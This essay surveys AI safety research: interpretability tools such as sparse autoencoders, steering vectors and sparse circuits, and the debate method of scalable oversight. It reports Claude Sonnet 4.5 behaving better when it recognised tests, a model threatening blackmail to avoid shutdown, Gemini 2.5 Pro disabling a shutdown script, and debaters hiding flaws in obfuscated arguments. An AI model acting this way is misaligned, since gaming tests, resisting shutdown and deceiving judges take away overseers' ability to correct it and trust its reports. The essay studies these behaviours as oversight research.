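Researchers had noticed such parts before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the history to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks could learn features a person can interpret. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of an image network detect edges and deeper layers respond to more complex patterns. Starting in 2017, Olah and his colleagues turned observations like these into a research programme in articles for the online publication *Distill*.

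Olah explained in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) why he preferred to start with the smallest parts of a neural network. A researcher might think that a layer of an image network contains a dog-head detector, and test this by training a simple classifier on the layer's activity. The classifier may work well even if the layer has no such detector, because it can predict a dog's head from features such as snouts, fur and eyes. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that the detector exists. A claim about a small circuit is safer, because anyone can check it by following the arithmetic. Olah did not expect people to work at that level forever, just as programmers rarely read the machine instructions their code is translated into.

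He also answered the worry that a large network has too many features to study. Features often come in families, such as the same shape at different angles, and some recur across networks. If that held generally, people could study the families instead of each feature, and what they learned from one network would help with the next.

The agenda was meant to make AI safer. Developers would like to say that a model will never lie to its users, but tests can only show how it behaved on the cases they tried. Olah hoped that researchers could go through a complete set of features one by one, and so make claims about everything a model might do. He was committed to the agenda even though he called this idea vague and highly speculative, with "a significant chance of not working". He also thought that in such a young field, researchers would learn more by following their curiosity and taste than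 by reasoning backwards from safety goals. Google DeepMind's team came to disagree about this in 2025.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes the neuron hard to interpret, even though it is the obvious unit to study. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across several neurons, and the directions overlap.

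A network with two neurons can store three features this way. Feature A is the pattern (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). These patterns point in three evenly spaced directions. To read a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in the feature's pattern, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
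|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when only one feature is present but wrong when two are. If each of the three features independently appears in 1% of inputs, two or more appear together in only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them, so the network can represent a third feature while rarely making a mistake. If each appeared in half of all inputs, mistakes would affect 57% of the inputs that contain any of them. Superposition therefore suits rare features, and most topics in ordinary text are rare.

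Studying these neurons one at a time would be confusing. Neuron 1 reacts to all three features, and neuron 2 goes up for B and down for C. The features are there, but no neuron corresponds to B or C alone.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo superposition. It takes the activity *x* of one layer of a model and rewrites it as a much longer list of numbers *f*, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the activity from that list. Each entry in the list has its own direction, and the rebuilt activity *x̂* is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the size of its entry. Training adjusts the SAE to make this loss as small as possible:

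loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activity and the rebuilt version. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the size of the entries. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty.

The penalty pushes the SAE towards the right directions. When feature B is present in the example above, the activity is (−0.5, 0.87). An SAE that has learned the directions of A, B and C can rebuild this with one entry of size 1, for a penalty of λ. One that used the neurons' own directions would need entries of 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. Both rebuild the activity exactly, so the lower penalty leads training to favour the SAE with the real features.

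The penalty also trains the SAE to slightly underestimate the strength of every feature. With λ at 0.1, an entry of 1 gives a loss of 0.1, but an entry of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.0975. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) proposed a design that dealt with side effects of this penalty and improved on the usual methods.

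A harder problem is that nobody has a list of a language model's real features to compare the entries with. A low loss shows that a few entries at a time can rebuild the model's activity, but not that the model itself uses those entries.

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* nonetheless drew many researchers to SAEs in 2023, and by mid-2024 researchers had used them to extract features from models with billions of parameters. Anthropic then moved from features to circuits. *Circuit Tracing*, published in 2025, replaces parts of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. The transcoder imitates what those parts compute but is easier to understand, and researchers can use it to draw a graph of the steps from a prompt to the answer. The method works on large commercial models, but the graph describes the transcoder, which only approximates the original.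 The graph also leaves out how the model computes which earlier words to attend to, and researchers need a new one for each prompt.

### What the critics said

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie wrote one of the best-known early critiques, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, in 2023. After he gave a talk on AI risk and then one on interpretability, a listener asked what the point of interpretability research was, and he had no good answer. Pictures of what neurons respond to were pretty, but he doubted that they were reliable or useful. He had never seen anyone in industry use a popular method for highlighting the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. He admitted that these were impressions and that most of the research did not aim to be useful yet, then asked whether it could be useful even in principle.

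Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was among several researchers outside the AI companies who argued for judging interpretability by practical results, but he was not hostile to the field. He co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, several people from Anthropic and others. The paper listed what the field still lacked.

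Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, went further in May 2025, when he and Laura Hiscott published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* in AI Frontiers. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for more work on interpretability and hoped for something like an MRI scanner for AI within five to ten years.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that a large model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain. Meteorologists don't forecast by tracking every molecule, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron. They added that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind may take up a kilobyte. If that explanation were accurate, the model could probably have been far smaller. An explanation that keeps only the main patterns will lose the unusual cases, which are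 often the dangerous ones.

Their other evidence was a list of disappointments:

- A widely used way of highlighting the important parts of an image gave almost the same pictures after researchers had replaced layers of the network with random numbers.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning, until researchers tried a different set of sentences.
- DeepMind researchers spent months finding the neurons behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and their explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

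They recommended working from the top down instead, with representation engineering. Researchers using this method look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Hendrycks helped develop the method, so he had a stake in the comparison.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Barez and colleagues class image highlighting as a separate family of methods from mechanistic interpretability. The BERT neuron behaved as superposition predicts, and SAEs were an attempt to solve that problem. Olah had also warned that top-down searches easily find support for false ideas, as with the dog's head. The argument about unusual cases is much harder to answer, because Olah's safety goal was to rule out bad behaviour everywhere. If an explanation covers 99% of what a model does, the behaviour people fear could still be in the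 other 1%.

### Google DeepMind tests its own tool

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, had spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In March 2025 it published a test of whether SAEs helped with a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were going to make models understandable, they should already enable something that was difficult without them.

The team chose to detect when a user wants help with something harmful. The standard tool is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in a layer's activity by a learned weight and adds up the results. They compared this with probes that could use only a few SAE features. They expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training examples.

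The researchers used a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma 2 model. They used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 from different datasets for the test on unfamiliar material. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying, and kept certain jailbreaks for the final test. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request.

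The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. Probes that used about 20 features could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe using the SAE's reconstruction of the activity also did worse than one using the original activity, so the SAE had apparently lost some of the relevant information.

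SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that the team's harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in brackets. The team corrected this before the comparison, and the correction probably helped the linear probes too.

This is good evidence that the SAEs of 2025 were a poor choice for this task, but weaker evidence about whether understandable features exist. Perhaps the model has no single concept of harmful intent, and the linear probe succeeds by combining many small clues. The team also became less sure that relying on fewer concepts should help on unfamiliar prompts. If it doesn't, even a perfect SAE might have done worse than the probe.

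Other results strengthened the case. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe across many datasets and could not find a way of adding SAEs that consistently beat simple methods alone. They had wanted SAEs to perform better, and in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* they described how early results had repeatedly looked promising until they tried harder to find a good simple method to compare with. The true features of real models are unknown, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

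Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour and did not tell others to stop working on them.

### The pivot of December 2025

Nine months later the team changed its goal as well as its tools. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had stopped trying to explain completely how networks work and would focus on problems that seemed important for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

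Its main example came from Anthropic. In the company's usual alignment tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved especially well when it did. A team led by Jack Lindsey found a pattern in the model's activity that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it while the model worked. The measured rate then rose to about 8%.

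The tool was a steering vector, which is the difference between a model's recorded activity on two contrasting prompts. Here the researchers used a single pair of prompts that differed in whether the situation looked like a test. SAEs did no better, despite years of work on them. Lindsey's team could use the vector while understanding very little of how the model recognised tests.

The 8% figure could be too high or too low. The pattern might have contained something related to bad behaviour as well as awareness of tests, so subtracting it could have caused some of the misalignment. Google DeepMind mentioned this possibility and thought it unlikely. Anthropic also did not remove the awareness completely, so the true rate in situations the model takes to be real could be higher than 8%.

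The team gave two kinds of reason for changing course. One was that models had become more interesting to study. Before 2025 they hardly ever acted differently because they recognised a test, so nobody could practise removing that behaviour. The other was disappointment with the ambitious programme, including the team's own part in it:

- SAEs left a significant error in their reconstructions, which showed no sign of going away.
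- Networks often compensate when researchers disable a part, so experiments that remove a part can give a false idea of what it does.
- Modern systems write long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many steps, and most existing methods struggle with this.
- Models designed to be understandable from the start looked too expensive to compete with leading ones.

It also thought AGI might arrive within two to five years, and gave extra weight to work that would pay off by then.

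The team proposed measuring progress with proxy tasks. Researchers can measure success at a proxy task today, and would accept it as evidence of progress towards a goal they cannot measure directly. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently during tests, the proxy task might be to stop a current model from doing so. The team blamed its slow progress in 2024 on the lack of such tasks. It had been improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity without knowing what a somewhat lower error would make possible.

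It also recommended trying the simplest method first. When the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems, the researchers read the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused about which of two instructions took priority. They rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown did, and the model then always complied, so they didn't need to examine the network's internals.

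Proxy tasks can mislead people too. The team gave the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write that they should lie. It would score perfectly on an easy test but miss strategic deception. The team also pointed out a weakness in a study it admired, in which researchers searched for a goal that others had secretly trained into a model. The researchers had access to data that included the suspicious training documents, so a good text search could find the answer.

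Olah's argument for curiosity was the most serious objection, and Richard Ngo made a version of it in the comments when he complained that thinking about marginal impact leads people away from basic science. The team had already acknowledged that this might be true. Its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven work the field needed, but thought that many researchers enjoyed it too much to need encouragement. They advised people to explore for about two weeks, which is a short time to find a new scientific theory, and then look for a task on which their insight made a difference.

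### Gao's defence

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied on 5 December 2025 in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He said the opinions were his own and not those of OpenAI's interpretability team.

Gao compared the pragmatic approach to finding a fault in a program by making it print messages as it runs. Each message gives a small clue, and the clues can suggest the wrong explanation. A debugger lets the programmer stop the program and look at its internal state, which often reveals several false assumptions at once. He thought looking at the internal state would matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model could be either scheming or well behaved.

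His other main argument was that AGI will probably be very different from current models, so safety researchers need knowledge that still applies when the models change. A programmer who knows why a fix works can predict which changes will undo it, or at least notice the problem in time, but one who just changed settings until the program worked can't predict when it will break again. Gao wrote that many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point, and that their users hope they will last long enough.

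He rejected the idea that ambitious work has no way to measure progress. Researchers can write down what they think each feature means, predict its activity from the description alone, replace the real activity with those predictions, and measure how much worse the model performs. For circuits they can use causal scrubbing, which replaces activity inside the model with activity from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies the swap should make no difference. If the explanation is right, the model's behaviour stays the same.

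By the strictest of these measures, every existing method scores zero. Gao admitted this and took it as a sign that the field had plenty of room to improve. He thought researchers should start with looser measures and gradually make them stricter. He also saw that this gradual tightening creates a bad incentive, because a paper that explains the same behaviour under a stricter measure looks no more impressive than the last one. The zero scores support Google DeepMind's view of how far the field has to go, but they also mean that researchers cannot easily fool themselves into thinking they have finished.

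### Circuits with most of the weights removed

Gao's best evidence came from his own team. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, so the model had little opportunity to spread one concept over many neurons.

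For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as much of the model as possible while it could still do the task, and called what remained the circuit. At the same level of performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones. A model could still do a task as well with everything outside the circuit disabled, but did severely worse when only the circuit was disabled.

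One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model does this with a circuit of nine connections. Near the start of the model, one neuron becomes active at any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head, which copies information from earlier positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The model then outputs the matching mark.

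A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages, over all the text so far, a signal that appears at each opening bracket. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists. With invented numbers, two opening brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list grows to 40 symbols, its average falls to 0.05, and the circuit wrongly closes it with one bracket. The sparse model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers had learned something about ordinary models from a circuit in a sparse one, and Gao's argument depends on this kind of transfer.

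Gao contrasted these circuits with one from 2022 for how a small language model works out who receives something in a sentence. That circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in all, and it left out another major part of the network. His team needed only half a dozen channels and neurons to explain behaviour that he considered about as complex. Gao acknowledged that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the earlier researchers studied an existing model, while his team trained new models to be easy to interpret.

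Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues wrote that their method could never fully explain a leading model. They had interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and had chosen those circuits because they looked simple. Even under good conditions, they expected circuits for complex behaviour to be huge, and they acknowledged that such behaviour might have no simple description.

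They suggested two ways forward. One is to build a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, in the hope that the same kinds of circuit appear in larger systems. The other is to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one with trained translators, called bridges, and to explain only a narrow part of its behaviour, such as deception. In a first trial, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a text. The bridge carried the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. A second trial, on a different task, had a weaker effect.

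### Can anyone fully understand a network?

A commenter on Gao's post argued that full understanding is impossible if it means that a person can answer any question about a model, because the model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Gao might answer that the person only needs to consider the details relevant to one question. But to be certain of the answer, the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes it. If Gao then settled for answers that are usually reliable, the commenter did not see how his programme differed from the pragmatic one.

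The commenter objected to promising something that probably cannot exist, but still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue and thought they were more likely to apply to future systems. Gao had already written that full understanding might be impossible, and defended the work as a big gamble that could bring big benefits. The objection barely weakens the case for research on sparse circuits, but it is a reason to doubt Olah's hope of proving that a model will never lie.

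Another commenter gave what may be the best reason to keep pursuing ambitious interpretability. Most pragmatic methods find a warning signal inside a model, and developers will be tempted to change the model until the signal disappears. This can teach the model to hide the signal while the problem remains. Understanding the cause would let developers correct it directly, and might also be harder for the model to evade. The commenter's argument depended on researchers having several more years, or on AI doing much of the work.

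### Where the groups stand in late 2026

Anthropic has moved towards practical uses while still pursuing general explanations. In July 2026, its paper *A global workspace in language models* introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer of a model, researchers measure how a small change in the layer's activity would alter the words the model produces now or later, and average this over 1,000 prompts. They can then translate the layer's activity at any moment into a list of words the model is ready to produce, whether or not it ever produces them.

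In one experiment, Claude had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens but not in the text. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8, which shows that it was using the pattern to reason.

Anthropic also re-examined Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. In a staged scenario where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, it never did, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers turned off the patterns for these words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This agrees with the earlier rise from 0% to 8%, but both experiments interfere with the model, so side effects might explain both results.

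The lens is far from a complete explanation. The patterns it reads make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper, adds that the basic version finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and that the results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Anthropic also continues to work on older tools. The May issue of its *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a study of how to predict which features will change a model's behaviour, and in June Anthropic reported on a new type of SAE.

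Google DeepMind did not drop SAEs entirely either. Three weeks after announcing the pivot, it released Gemma Scope 2, the successor to a collection of SAEs that outside researchers can use on its open models. DeepMind's commitment to proxy tasks and Gao's to full understanding remain the standard statements of the two positions. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still used them to define pragmatic and ambitious interpretability.

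Other researchers have used OpenAI's sparse models in their own work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether individual weights have meanings that a person can state. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models had such meanings, a far larger share than in ordinary models. This goes beyond the original paper, which explained a few chosen circuits, but it does not reduce the cost of training such models.

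Among other independent researchers, some split a network's weights into simpler components instead of its activity, and ARC looks for algorithms that can use a model's structure without a person having to understand it. Researchers also still do a lot of work on SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites 2026 papers on using SAEs to steer a model's reasoning, choose training data and improve search.

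Barez and colleagues rate ambitious interpretability high on robustness to deceptive models and low on scalability, with results still mainly from small, controlled settings. They rate pragmatic work medium on robustness and high on scalability. The high robustness rating describes what ambitious methods would offer if they worked, since nobody has yet explained a leading model well enough to test it.

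### Did the correction come late?

Google DeepMind's team chose a test that its favoured method could fail, published the failure, and explained what it had done wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues did the same with a method they wanted to succeed. In Zollman's simulations, stubborn researchers help a field if they eventually respond to evidence. These researchers responded within about two years of the paper that started the enthusiasm.

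The test could still have come sooner. Linear probes, the method that beat SAEs, had been a standard tool since about 2017, and a smaller version of the comparison was possible as soon as people had SAEs for language models, in 2023. The team wrote that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it learned little about whether SAEs worked, and that measuring the wrong thing had made its progress much slower than necessary. It also credited Casper and others with making many of its points earlier. Hendrycks, who had doubted the approach for years, blamed the delay partly on "genius worship" of Olah.

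Hendrycks was right about more than SAEs. The steering vector that exposed Claude Sonnet 4.5 is close to the representation engineering he recommended, and it needed no theory of circuits. But his claim that the returns from interpretability had been roughly nonexistent is too harsh. SAEs and related tools showed that models have internal signs of whether they know facts about a person, and that they plan a poem's rhymes in advance. The researchers who worked on Claude's awareness of tests had also learned to work with a model's internal activity through years of mechanistic interpretability.

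It is harder to argue that the broader change of goal came late. Its main example depended on a model that behaved differently when it noticed it was being tested. Such models did not exist in 2023, so a team that had turned to proxy tasks then would have had much less to practise on.

Google DeepMind's advice was for the next person deciding what to work on, and it said that ambitious work should continue as one bet among several. As in the example of ten researchers, this is good advice only if the ambitious side has more people than its prospects justify. The team admitted that this was hard to judge. It had the impression that most people in the field favoured curiosity-driven basic science, but was less sure how much of that work was in practice an attempt to reverse-engineer whole networks.

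## Debate, an oversight method repaired after it broke

Debate is a method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work too hard for people to check unaided. It gives a second AI system a reason to expose the first one's mistakes. Unlike interpretability, it does not involve looking inside the model.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) begins with tasks of increasing difficulty. People can show a machine how to do the easiest ones. They can't demonstrate a backflip in a robot's body, but they can tell a good backflip from a bad one, so developers can train the robot on their judgments. On harder tasks these judgments become unreliable, because an answer may contain a flaw that a person would not notice alone. Another AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might be mistaken too, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the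 exchange becomes a debate.

### One debate about a holiday

In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One AI system, Alice, answers Alaska, and another, Bob, answers Bali. The judge thinks Bali sounds warmer. Alice then says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate is a zero-sum game, which Bob wins if Alice has no answer to that.

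Alice cannot switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Alaska was not the best answer. The debaters also don't list everything relevant, such as the beaches and the weather. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single branch. If both debaters are strong, the judge can learn a lot about the whole tree from that branch. Similarly, an amateur can judge two Go professionals by watching one game and seeing who wins.

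Neither debater has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. Developers would use the verdicts only for training, after which the model could answer questions without debating. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this was true in a given setting.

### How a weak judge can settle hard questions

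Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 100. The answer is 25, but Alice says 26. She has to split her claim in two, so she says there are 15 primes below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. Bob objects to the 11, since the number is 10. Alice splits again, claiming 6 primes from 50 to 74 and 5 from 75 to 99, and Bob objects to the 5. After about seven splits, Alice is left claiming that one particular number is prime, perhaps 91. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins.

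The judge has only added small numbers and checked one of them. A debate over all numbers of up to 100 digits would need about 333 splits, although nobody could list all those numbers.

Irving and colleagues turned this into a theorem by replacing the human judge with a simple program. The program must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can solve problems in the class P. If one AI system gives it a solution to check, it can solve problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify. With two debaters and a polynomial number of turns, it can solve problems in PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. One example is finding the perfect move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

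The proof is short because any PSPACE problem can be written as a game between Alice and Bob, who take turns making statements to a judge. The answer is yes if Alice can get the judge to agree with her whatever Bob replies at each turn. Perfect players in a debate play that game.

The theorem depends on perfect play. To choose which half to challenge in the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains. He always knows, because the theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

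Their one formal experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a network to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters saw the whole picture, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and took turns revealing pixels to the network. The honest debater won for 88.9% of the pictures. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these debates, the liar had to name a false digit in advance. When it could change its digit during the debate, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels.

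The debaters could not lie about the pixels they revealed, so the experiment did not show how people would judge arguments in words. The paper listed many reasons to worry about that. People may believe whatever they already wanted to believe, and training a powerful system to be convincing sounds like training it to deceive. Another worry was that many judgements depend on weighing several lines of evidence together, while a debate follows only one.

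### The flaw that nobody could find

Irving hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to test debate with people as both debaters and judges. *Writeup*, an early report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, lists Irving among the project's main researchers. The debaters argued about physics problems that were too hard for the judge. To qualify as judges, candidates took a short test in which they had to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

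Dishonest debaters soon found ways to win, and the team changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters avoided the weak parts of their case, so the team required them to state explicit claims and examine one in detail. Others used vague words and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the team added a teammate who had seen only the start of the debate and had to explain what the words meant. Debaters also benefited from overconfidence, because one who claims to be 99.99% sure of something with a 98% chance of being true will look better than an honest opponent 98% of the time. The team therefore scored probabilities by their accuracy.

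The team then found a problem it could not fix. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, meaning one with a flaw that no one involved can feasibly locate, even if they know it is there.

This can happen with prime numbers, because debaters can know that a number is not prime without knowing what divides it. If an odd number *n* is prime, dividing 2^(n−1) by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, which shows that 91 is not prime without using its factors, 7 and 13. Similar tests work on numbers with hundreds of digits, whose factors the debaters could not find.

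Suppose Alice claims that a large composite number is prime, arguing that it has no factors below some point and none above it. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that one of these statements is false, but not which one. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he picked in two, and he faces the same problem again. Alice can then say that Bob would have found a flaw if there were one.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, because Bob might persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof behind his test. In the physics debates, however, they saw no such easy way to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones.

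They also gave a general recipe for the dishonest debater, who picks a related subclaim that has about an even chance of being true, then argues that it is true and that it supports the false answer. The debater then defends each of those arguments in the same way. In a version that uses formal logic, every round doubles the number of steps, and exactly one of them is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and a judge who checked 100 at random would miss the false one nine times in ten.

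Judges cannot protect themselves by rejecting every long argument, because honest arguments can be long too. Debaters wrote out about 30 steps for each of two honest physics arguments, and that was less than half of the steps needed. A dishonest opponent can claim that such an argument must contain a mistake, and the honest debater may be unable to show otherwise. Experts often know an answer through concepts they learned from experience. An argument that spells out every step for a layperson no longer follows the expert's own reasoning, so the expert may not be able to find errors in it quickly.

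This removed much of the hope that the PSPACE theorem had offered. If the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify in full. Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier. The new finding was that people could often exploit it in ordinary language.

### A debater who is allowed to be unsure

Irving worked on the problem again with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), they designed a debate that an honest player can win without needing much more computing power than a dishonest one. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. For a large piece of software, the programmer would have to document how every part works in enough detail to answer any criticism.

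In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced a protocol that goes back to exploring one branch of an argument. One debater, Alice the prover, makes the argument, and the other, Bob the estimator, only has to say how likely its parts are to be true.

1. Alice answers the question and breaks her reason into a few subclaims.
2. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
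3. Alice chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. She breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and Bob assigns probabilities to those.
5. They continue until the claim is simple enough for a human judge to decide.

Alice earns points when Bob's new probabilities differ from his earlier one in the direction she predicted, and loses points when they differ in the other direction. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's new probabilities. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and later rounds count for more.

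Suppose, for example, that Alice's argument needs ten subclaims to be true, and both players know that exactly one is false but neither knows which. Under the old rules Bob had to find it, and would usually fail. Now he can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still say that the main claim is certainly false. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, and the judge then decides whether it is true, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so her average gain is zero. She also gains nothing on average by saying that 90% is too high.

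In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that under this protocol a dishonest Alice cannot win on average against the best Bob. He can always find probabilities that she cannot tell from the truth, using computing power that the paper describes as comparable to hers. They also prove that an honest Alice can guarantee herself a positive score against any Bob, however powerful, if her argument meets two conditions.

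The first condition is provability, which means Alice must be able to answer every subclaim in her argument correctly, not just the main question.

The second is stability: small errors about the subclaims must not add up to a large error about the conclusion. The paper measures stability with a number, ρ. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

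Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of the 12 do. The claim fails only if at least two of the eight are wrong, which gives a ρ of 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. A chain of ten steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 10, so a 5% chance of error in each step could produce a 50% chance of error in the chain.

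If either condition fails, the protocol may reject an honest argument, but it still gives Alice no reason to make a false one, which is a sensible way for a safety method to fail. Rejecting honest arguments could still make the method much less useful, because mathematical proofs and many other careful arguments depend on every step.

The guarantees also weaken as debates get longer. An honest Alice is guaranteed a score of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the number of levels below the main claim. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096 of what is at stake in the last round, which would be a faint signal for training. The bound on Bob's extra computation grows eightfold with every subclaim in a round, so ten subclaims would multiply it by about a billion. These are the worst cases the proof allows, and a trained Bob might need far less computation.

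The first version of the main theorem was wrong. It defined stability by each subclaim's probability given the truth of earlier ones, instead of by its overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the error and became co-authors of the version dated July 2026.

### Barnes's verdict

In a comment on the 2025 announcement, Barnes wrote that the technical work had really impressed her, but she did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading and believed it would change. The 2026 version kept the title, although its abstract refers only to mitigating the problem.

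Irving agreed with her. He wanted more experiments with people and more collections of questions designed to provoke obfuscation. He thought the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem, and that researchers had therefore not studied it closely enough.

His colleague Jacob Pfau was less ready to concede. He suggested that the result should change the minds of people who had thought obfuscation let liars win, since the new protocol prevents this. Barnes replied that she had always seen the difficulty as telling honest arguments from dishonest ones. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated stops liars, but it also makes honest debaters lose. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in the 2020 report.

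Their disagreement is about how often true answers have stable arguments. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also thought counterexamples were easy to find, though perhaps rare. Brown-Cohen and Irving left the question open.

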